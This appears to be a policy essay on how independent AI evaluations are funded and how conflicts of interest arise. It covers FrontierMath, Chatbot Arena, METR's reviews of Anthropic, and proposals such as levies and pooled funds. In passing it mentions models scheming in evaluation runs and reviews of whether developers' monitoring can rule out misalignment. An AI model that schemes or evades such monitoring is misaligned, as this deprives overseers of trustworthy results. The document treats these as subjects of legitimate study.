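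Low effort is harder to detect, because a weak test of an unsafe model can produce the same score as a good test of a safe one. Delay and wording can also have innocent causes. If an evaluator took 60 days to publish bad results and 20 days to publish good ones, it might fear the developer, or bad results might need more checking. An investigator would have to compare evaluators with and without ties to the developer, not just good results with bad ones.

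### Industry sponsorship of drug and device trials

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship because researchers there can compare thousands of studies. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by sponsor. The review was published by Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence.

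Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The ratio for harms, 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), was too imprecise to be useful.

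On the usual checks of quality, sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomising patients and keeping track of them, and better at hiding who had received which treatment. But their conclusions were only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their own results. If 90% of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their data, about 75% of sponsored studies would have done so. This suggests that sponsorship affects how conclusions are worded, so a reader who checks only a study's methods could miss the effect.

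The comparison is observational, so some of the gap could have other causes. For example, a company may pay for trials mainly when it already expects its drug to work. Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-funded ones. Companies' expectations cannot easily explain this result, because rival drugs cannot all be better than each other. The researchers pointed to choices such as the dose of the competing drug and the way the trials reported their outcomes.

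Non-publication was also common where researchers could measure it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and published only three as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the regulator's files.

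AI evaluation shares the conditions that allow this. The maker of a product has a great deal at stake, evaluators have many choices about design, and much of the data is private. There are also differences that make it wrong to borrow the 1.27 and apply it to AI:

- A drug company wants its drug to work, but it is less obvious what an AI developer wants. A high score on a cyberattack test may worry regulators and impress customers at the same time.
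- The Cochrane review compares studies by who paid for them. Many outside AI evaluators receive tokens and access from developers instead of money, and developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves.
- Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because companies had to give them to the regulator. There is no public register of AI evaluations.
- Another team can often repeat a test on a released AI model within days. Repeating a drug trial takes years. This should make bias in AI easier to catch, except in tests of unreleased models or of versions that developers later withdraw.

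Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that media attention and developers' interests both reward dramatic findings about what a model can do. A report that a model schemed in 1% of runs gets almost as good a headline as a report that it did so in 50%. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in their system cards. On this account, a tie to a developer could lead an evaluator to exaggerate its findings as easily as to play them down, so a study that looked only for suspiciously mild reports would miss the exaggerated ones.

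### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, its test of unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while no earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI paid for the problems or that it could see most of them.

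Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. After a contributor complained online in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It had told only some of them that an AI company was involved, and had not named the company.

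Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but Besiroglu described this as a verbal agreement.

The failure of disclosure is not in dispute. OpenAI also had an advantage over its competitors because it could study the problems and check its answers, and they could not. Neither fact proves that the 25% score was false. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the immediate question is whether it used its access to raise the score, not whether Epoch AI skewed a result for its client.

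In April 2025, Epoch AI ran the released version of o3 and reported a much lower score, about 10%. The difference was too large to be chance. With 180 problems in the earlier version of the test and 290 in the later one, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 180 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 290), or less than 4 percentage points. But Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing, and that the two sets of problems were different. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. So the gap is good evidence that readers should not have taken the first score to describe the product, but it is poor evidence of cheating.

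Epoch AI published a number less than half as high as OpenAI's, which counts against the idea that it was protecting its client.

The withheld problems allow a better test of whether OpenAI gained from its access. If a model had learned the answers, it should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 whose solutions it lacked. This comparison could have exposed bias but did not, though the withheld problems may have been easier and the result is not direct evidence about o3.

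### Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena ranks models with ratings based on millions of user votes. To vote, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators started the site as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, using grants and donations, including from Google's Kaggle platform. They formed a company, LMArena, in 2025.

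*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), a study of about two million votes, found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

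Choosing the best of many scores produces an upward bias even if every version is equally good, because each score contains some luck. The expected size is roughly:

> Expected excess = m(N) × standard error of each score

m(N) is how far the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard errors. It is about 2 for 27 versions, so if each score had a standard error of 6 rating points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 12 points better than it was. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale on the live site. Two identical copies of one model received ratings 17 points apart, and two different versions of another model were 38 points apart.

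LMArena replied that any developer could submit private versions, that its policy had been public for a year, and that a developer who submits more tests has not treated anyone else unfairly. It estimated that luck added only about 11 points after 50 versions, and said this benefit would disappear as users cast new votes on the released model. It also objected that the researchers' simulation confused luck with real differences, because picking one of 27 versions is product development if that version really is better.

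That last argument is sound only if the developer releases the version it tested, which Meta had not done with Llama 4. The model that reached second place on LMArena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version came 32nd when the site added it. LMArena said Meta's conduct did not match what it expected from developers, and tightened its rules. Even if luck played no part in the ranking, people who relied on it learned about a model they could not download.

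The dispute about data is less settled. Singh and colleagues trained a small model with and without data from the site, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard was 49.9% with the data and 23.5% without it. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions instead of live human votes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the data helps a developer prepare for this style of test, but it doesn't measure how many places a developer would gain in the real ranking.

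Several of the critics had an interest too, because they worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company whose models compete on the site.

Unequal access to Chatbot Arena is well documented, as is at least one misleading result, but a link to funding is not. Nobody has shown that a donor paid for a higher ranking. Meta's advantage came from testing many private versions and choosing which one to show. A site with no commercial backers could have adopted the same rules and had the same problem.

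### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR depends on AI developers but repeatedly criticised Anthropic in 2026, which suggests that such dependence does not reliably soften evaluations. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their free tokens and needs their agreement to see unreleased models or internal data.

The first of these reviews appeared in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, and said Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The staff survey behind the report was too small, had imprecise questions, and provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

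METR's criticism in October concerned the risk from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

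Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from the company, and did not change any conclusion.

On 5 November METR published two more documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reasons are in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a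 factor near 1.3 or 3.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this milder account with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Five days after METR's reviews came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

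**What Anthropic redacted.** METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic said it removed the material because the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

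METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the published evidence as only the part of a stronger case that METR could show. That may be correct, but no outsider can confirm it, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

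Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed METR's estimate, and the company's commercial reason for redaction is believable. But redaction prevents another team from checking the work, which is the main protection against bias. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a view, Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. The cancellation did affect what the evaluation found, because it left that question unanswered.

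METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The strongest point in METR's favour is that Anthropic gave it more access after it criticised the company. In August, after the May review, Anthropic began giving METR "unprecedented access" to internal data, in METR's words as quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic also let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. A developer that punished criticism would be unlikely to do this.

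There are two reasons for caution. In all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the argument or the evidence but accepted that the risk was low at the time. The record therefore does not include the hardest case, in which an evaluator says a company's model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees. The estimate of faster progress is also not clearly bad news for Anthropic. A company that doubles the speed at which it improves its models may alarm regulators but could please investors, which is the ambiguity Leicht described.

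The other reason comes from METR, which studied the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the study's design and decisions along the way. Companies could drop out at any point without the public being told. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question.

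METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships, which makes this the most direct evidence available that a tie has influenced an AI evaluation, though a careful evaluator with no ties might also leave out a weak and marginal claim. The ties appear to have affected wording and detail. METR stands by its conclusions, and the four companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and then made small corrections and additions.

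### Is access a bigger problem than money?

METR's admission is about access, since none of the four companies was paying it. That fits Lawrence Chan's remark to Axios about having to stay on developers' "good side". Leicht is also concerned that evaluations depend on developers' voluntary decisions. Neither says outright that access matters more than money, and Leicht worries about money too, noting that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for work for their sister organisations.

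Access is probably a harder problem than funding. If an evaluator with ten equal donors loses one, it has to replace a tenth of its budget, and it can use any other donor's money. But access to Google's unreleased models cannot replace lost access to Anthropic's. More donors would make METR less dependent on any one of them, but would not make lost access easier to replace.

The opposing view is that an evaluator's reputation is its main asset, so it has more to lose from a soft report than from an angry developer. A diverse group of funders supports this, because an evaluator that can pay its staff without the developer can afford a quarrel. Both arguments fit into one rough comparison. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would soften a report if:

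> q × A > p × R

Here q is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing access, A is the value of that access, p is the chance that outsiders discover the softening, and R is the money the evaluator would lose from a damaged reputation. Suppose q is 10 percentage points, A is $5 million, and R is $20 million in lost donations. Softening the report would gain the evaluator an expected $500,000. If p were 10%, softening would also cost an expected $2 million, so the evaluator would do better to report honestly. If p were only 1%, the expected cost would be $200,000, and softening would leave the evaluator $300,000 better off.

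The numbers are invented, and people who choose this work usually care about more than their employer's income. But the comparison shows why redactions matter even if they change no conclusion. Redactions lower p, and concern for their reputation restrains evaluators only where somebody can catch them. A public record of criticism also helps by lowering q, because a company that has praised outside evaluation would embarrass itself by throwing out a well-known critic.

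An evaluator that also earned $3 million a year from the developer would have $8 million to lose instead of $5 million. Refusing payment is therefore worthwhile, but the evaluator could still lose what only the developer can supply.

### Critics who reject the arrangement

Some critics think these distinctions overlook the main problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give teams such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR is not independent, has far too few staff, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. By contrast, bank supervisors work for the government, and banks cannot remove them.

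Gyges also argues that refusing cash while accepting tokens means little, because tokens are the main product that AI companies sell. Gyges cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside from work on Anthropic if it were held to the standards for accountants.

The objection about power is the strongest of these, and METR's description of its terms supports it. The objection about tokens is weaker, because METR cannot spend the free tokens on salaries and, in its Anthropic assessment, used them mostly to analyse data. The claim that METR provides no check at all is hard to reconcile with the reviews of October and November, which came after Gyges wrote in September. Those reviews publicly disclosed information that Anthropic had presented more mildly. However, METR has not claimed the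 role that Gyges says it cannot fill. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR never intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and that its priority is to develop the science of evaluations.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI object to relying on evaluations, whoever funds them. They say this reverses the burden of proof, because companies should have to prove that a system is safe, but instead may build whatever they like until an outsider with limited access proves that it is dangerous. They also object that donors and taxpayers pay for tests that give the companies useful information and good publicity. Leicht supports evaluations but shares part of this worry, arguing that if companies release models regardless of the test results, people will get used to alarming results and take later warnings less seriously.

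Defenders reply that laws in Europe and California now attach duties to some of this testing, and that a regulator can act sooner if skilled evaluators already exist. Testing also has some effect already, since developers have fixed faults that government testers found before release. But the campaigners' argument does not depend on evaluators being biased. Even an honest test by a team with no financial conflicts of interest would serve the developer if the developer could advertise a good result and ignore a bad one.

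## How else could evaluations be paid for and protected?

Some of these problems require new sources of funding. Evaluators and their backers can reduce others more cheaply by changing the rules on the funding and access they already have.

### Rules for existing funding

**Disclosure** prevents hidden funding ties. If Epoch AI had been free to name OpenAI as its customer for FrontierMath, the mathematicians who wrote the problems could have decided whether they still wanted to take part. But disclosure would not have removed the tie or any influence it had. Disclosure also does little about topic selection. Readers can know that a company paid for a test of cyberattacks without knowing that nobody funded a study of emotional dependence. To reveal that gap, funders would have to publish their spending by topic and the proposals they rejected.

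**Recusal** prevents people with a stake in a result from shaping it. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires people to stand aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being evaluated, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These rules work for individuals, but an organisation that needs a developer's goodwill cannot stand aside without giving up the test.

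**Payment that doesn't depend on the result** prevents a developer from directly rewarding a favourable finding. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid higher pay for finding more failures, which could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate. Neither rule removes the incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again. Suppose a developer pays a fixed $300,000 per test, and rehires the evaluator 80% of the time after a mild report but 40% of the time after a harsh one. A harsh report then lowers the evaluator's expected future fees by $120,000, even though the fee for the current test is the same either way.

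Other sales to the same client can make the problem worse. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. American law has since barred auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban to stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they test. If the ban also covered software, Apollo Research would have to choose between testing a developer's models and selling that developer monitoring tools.

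**A right to publish** prevents a developer from suppressing or softening a report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, says developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. It withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, and says whether any redactions affect its conclusions. But a right to publish helps little if the developer withheld important evidence from the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass a test by refusing to cooperate.

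Evaluators who work inside a company need all these protections in their contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then agreed with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators' contracts settle access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection before the work starts. It also warns that too much developer control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence.

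They also suggest rotating evaluators so that nobody becomes too close to one company. The drawback is that each new team has to learn how the company works. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic's research, and a team that had never worked with the company might need longer.

### How fully do evaluators report?

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It disclosed, for example, that a team member was in job talks with Anthropic. The policy still relies on METR to notice its own conflicts and decide how serious they are.

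AEF-1 gives outsiders something to check against. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, wrote it to define the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them, evaluators need:

- access to the model that at least lets them ask it open-ended questions, and ideally lets them study its internal workings;
- enough computing and time to explore and repeat tests;
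- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results; and
- openness about their methods.

These conditions mainly guard against biased results, but an evaluator could meet all of them while testing only the subjects that funders like. The standard also judges one evaluation at a time, so it does not show whether an evaluator can afford the next one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control until the money runs out, but cloud and API credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

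Two of the African projects in that study show the difference. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to train and test speech-recognition models, and came close to meeting the standard. The Masakhane research community designed a test of commercial models in six African languages but ran it partly on free credits from OpenAI, which also employed several of the co-authors. Masakhane published independently, but it could see only the models' answers and would have had to stop the work if it lost access.

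Reporting falls far short of what these rules require. *Audit Cards* used its proposed reporting checklist to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, rating each item from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection, payment and conflicts of interest.

Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information on integrity, and they mostly described the people hired to provide human baselines, not the evaluators. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the British government institute, all scored zero. The scores cover only what each report contained, so a funding page on METR's website would not have counted. The reports also predate AEF-1.

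Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two on access and resources. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that longer reports take time from testing, and small evaluators may object to them for that reason, but stating who paid, how much and on what terms takes only a few sentences.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds on results that are already public. The software collects scores, details of how evaluators ran each test, and descriptions of the tests, then flags whatever is missing. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

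In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, third parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

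A difference in scores could come from bias, different settings or chance, and nobody can tell which without knowing the settings. Evaluation cards could therefore help expose biased results. They could also show which models have no published result on a given benchmark, but not which tests a funder turned down.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several backers and distributes it through a separate body. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund combines company money with philanthropic gifts. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first. The UK's Alignment Project is also a pooled fund, though its backers could score applications by their own criteria.

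Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, then choose and pay the evaluators. It would also rotate the evaluators assigned to each company and give them a protected way to report interference.

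Pooling money from several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. If five companies each provide a fifth of the money, an evaluator that angers one of them puts at most a fifth of the fund at risk. But all five may prefer mild tests, or tests of the same few subjects. If they can also leave at any time, the fund's managers have a reason to keep them happy.

Meta partly solved that problem when it set up its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and could not take the money back. The board could criticise Meta without losing that money, but it has needed further contributions from Meta to continue.

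The Health Effects Institute may be a better model for evaluations. It studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and it keeps its scientific review committees separate from its sponsors. A public funder has different interests from industry, and separate committees make it harder for any sponsor to steer a study.

The fund's effect on which topics get studied depends on who sets its agenda. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, to start the fund, with industry and civil society advising the nonprofit that runs it. A founding rule that reserved, say, a quarter of the money for topics chosen by people outside industry would help neglected topics more than a general promise to consider outsiders' views.

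### A levy with assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and take the choice of evaluator away from developers. They draw a comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

Their system would work as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund.
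2. A public or nonprofit oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for which kinds of test.
3. Evaluators bid for a test by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee on which companies have no vote rejects bids that are not good enough, compares the costs of the rest, and assigns the work. The company can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but cannot pick a replacement.
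5. A separate administrator pays the evaluator at agreed stages, without seeing the findings.
6. The oversight body checks a sample of the finished work and can disqualify poor evaluators.

Most of these steps have precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the regulator's reviews of their products.

Random assignment would keep evaluators from winning more work by being lenient. Suppose one of five qualified evaluators is lenient. A developer that could choose its evaluator would hire that one every time, and the other four would have a reason to copy it. If the committee assigned work at random, the lenient evaluator would get a fifth of the work, the same share as if it were strict.

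**How much a levy could raise.** Assume that five developers each invest $60 billion a year in AI and that each releases six models a year, in line with the average of about two months between releases that Kalkar and colleagues give. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate:

> Annual levy = 5 × $60 billion × 0.0005 = $150 million

That is nearly twice the $80 million a year that the British government originally planned for its institute. If 60% of it paid for first evaluations, each of the 30 models would have a budget of $3 million. A team of 20 people working for 20 business days, at an assumed $1,200 per person per day, would cost $480,000. Running PaperBench eight times would add about $76,000. More than $2.4 million would remain for other computing, secure test environments and trials with human participants.

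The other 40%, or $60 million, would cover repeat evaluations, new methods, public reporting and administration. If $22.5 million went to repeats, a second team could redo a quarter of the evaluations in full. Since few results now have a second source, repeats might be the levy's most valuable use.

The base for the levy matters as much as the rate. A developer that rents all its computing may have almost no capital spending, so it would pay very little and its cloud provider would pay instead. If investment fell by half, the budget for each model would also fall by half, but the tests would cost the same. Kalkar and colleagues prefer fees based on the amount and difficulty of the testing, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes. Such fees would match the cost of the work more closely, but a developer could dispute how difficult its model was to test.

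Even with a levy, assigned evaluators would still need access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each evaluator list the information it needs and that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes with binding decisions. A dispute could easily last longer than the days or weeks before a release. Bidding also takes time, so the administrator would probably need to choose teams before knowing exactly which models they would test.

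A levy could also worsen the imbalance in spending between topics. Suppose evaluators spend $100 million a year on catastrophic risks and $20 million on social harms, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the law limited a $150 million annual levy to catastrophic risks, the ratio would rise to 12.5 to 1. Reserving a fifth of the levy for social harms would lower it to 4.4 to 1.

Recent American laws and bills suggest the danger is real. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits for catastrophic risks. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments of these risks every six months. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus neglects more common harms, and that hospitals, schools and employers need tests of AI in their own settings. They may be right, but some of them work for organisations in the evaluation business, which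 could gain from a wider market.

California, Connecticut and Virginia also passed laws on independent evaluators in 2026, mostly to register, approve or study them. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any of the state laws as creating a common fund. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers, but this requirement does not stop a developer from choosing which auditor to hire.

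### Audits, procurement and public computing

Brundage and colleagues argue for audits that go beyond tests of single models. They think publishing more information cannot create enough trust, because some of it has to stay confidential and much of it takes expertise to interpret. Their proposed audits would also examine a developer's security and its internal use of AI. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social problems such as addiction to AI, which is a wider range of risks than the Illinois law covers.

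They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want all leading developers to meet at least this level. For the most advanced developers, they set a near-term goal of reaching the next level, where auditors see more private information and examine more of the company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible and ask philanthropists, governments and companies to fund the research needed to reach them.

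Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would check quality and could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several contributors to the paper have an interest in more auditing because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win some of this work.

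**Procurement** could create demand for such audits without a general law. A government department buying an AI system would list the required tests in its call for bids and exclude suppliers that refused them. If the supplier chose and paid the auditor, the usual conflict of interest would return, so the department could set aside part of the contract price and hire an evaluator itself. Reserving 1% of a $50 million contract would provide $500,000.

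Buyers have good reason to want accurate results, because they have to use the product. They also ask questions that general tests miss, such as whether a model gives safe advice to a hospital's own patients. But subjects that no department is responsible for would remain untested, and ministers could favour questions that suit their policies.

The contract also has to guarantee access to data. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency could not provide complete, credible data on time, which hindered later audits.

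Insurers could create demand in a similar way by charging less to developers that pass a credible evaluation. An insurer loses money if it trusts a lenient test, so it has an interest in honest results. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be too large and too connected for ordinary insurance, and that this approach would need clear laws on who pays for harm. Insurance would also direct testing towards harms that lead to claims, and few policies are likely to pay out for harms such as a gradual spread of stereotypes.

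**Reserved public computing** would suit evaluators who have staff but lack chips. The H100-generation government systems open to NAIRR users could supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year. Reserving 2% would provide 240,000 hours, worth $600,000 at $2.50 an hour. That would cover about 130 runs of MLE-bench at 1,800 GPU-hours per agent. Evaluators would still have to pay for tokens if the agents used closed models.

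A reserve would help with topic selection if it supported subjects that companies ignore. It would also provide computing that doesn't come from the developer being tested. But a new administration could change its priorities, as happened with NAIRR.

Governments can also run tests for everyone. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST started a programme in which developers submit models for testing on common data and tasks, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST publishes the results and keeps the test data out of models' training. This makes it harder for a developer to choose a test that favours its model, but developers still decide whether to submit a model, and the programme began with only three tasks.

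### Which kind of funding suits which test?

Nobody has tried these options side by side, so the ratings below are judgements about how each would probably work.

| Option | Independence from developers | Expertise | Speed | Model access | Who pays | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Low | High | Fast | Deep, on the developer's terms | Developer | Low |
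| Voluntary pooled fund | Medium | High | Medium | Voluntary | Developers and donors | Low |
| Levy with assigned evaluators | High | High if enough teams qualify | Slow unless teams are ready | Deep if the law requires it | Developers | High |
| Public procurement | High if the buyer hires the evaluator | Strong in the buyer's field | Tied to the purchase | Set by the contract | Buyer or supplier | High |
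| Reserved public computing | High | Depends on applicants | Weeks to months | Mainly open models | Taxpayers | High |

The best choice depends on the test. Thurnherr and colleagues use nine criteria to decide who should develop an evaluation, first identifying who is able to do it and then who is most suitable. The criteria about the risk are the expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the developer of the test has good reasons to prevent the harm. Others concern the method, including its cost and the model access it needs.

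Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might require classified data, and a mistake could be disastrous. The criteria therefore favour having a government body run the test, perhaps with specialist contractors, and funding it through public money or a levy rather than a developer's fee. However, Thurnherr and colleagues note that many biological tests need no classified data, so governments should not reserve all biological testing for themselves.

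A new test of bias needs less secrecy and benefits from several teams trying different approaches. Grants suit it better, especially grants from a fund that protects neglected topics, but they give the funder less control over quality.

Some tests depend so much on the details of one model that only its developer could realistically write them. An outside team could then check the design and repeat part of the work. If a danger is urgent and no test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues give more weight to whoever can build one quickly. A developer's conflict of interest might then be acceptable for a few weeks, but urgency would be a poor reason to let the developer control the test for years.

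These criteria help in choosing a suitable author for an evaluation of a known risk. They address bias and quality more than topic selection, so they are less useful for deciding whether a government should spend its next million dollars on weapons or privacy evaluations.

### Sharing results

Evaluators could save money by reusing one another's work, but they first need to know that two scores measure the same thing. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a long investigation that traced inconsistent results to different harnesses, the software that gives a model its questions and scores the answers. Every Eval Ever, a community project, offers a common format and a public collection of results. It can convert records from several widely used testing tools, so evaluators do not have to re-enter them.

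Suppose five evaluators each need the same $40,000 comparison of models. Running it five times would cost $200,000. If one evaluator ran it in full and shared the complete records, and the other four each repeated a random tenth, the total would be $56,000. The repeats would give some protection against error and bias in the shared results.

The shared records also label results as first-party, third-party or joint. The label identifies who ran a test but not necessarily who paid for it, so a funding field would be useful. A common collection can also show which subjects have few results, but it cannot show tests that evaluators finished and never published unless they registered their plans in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans before testing starts and explain any later changes.

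### Protecting good-faith researchers

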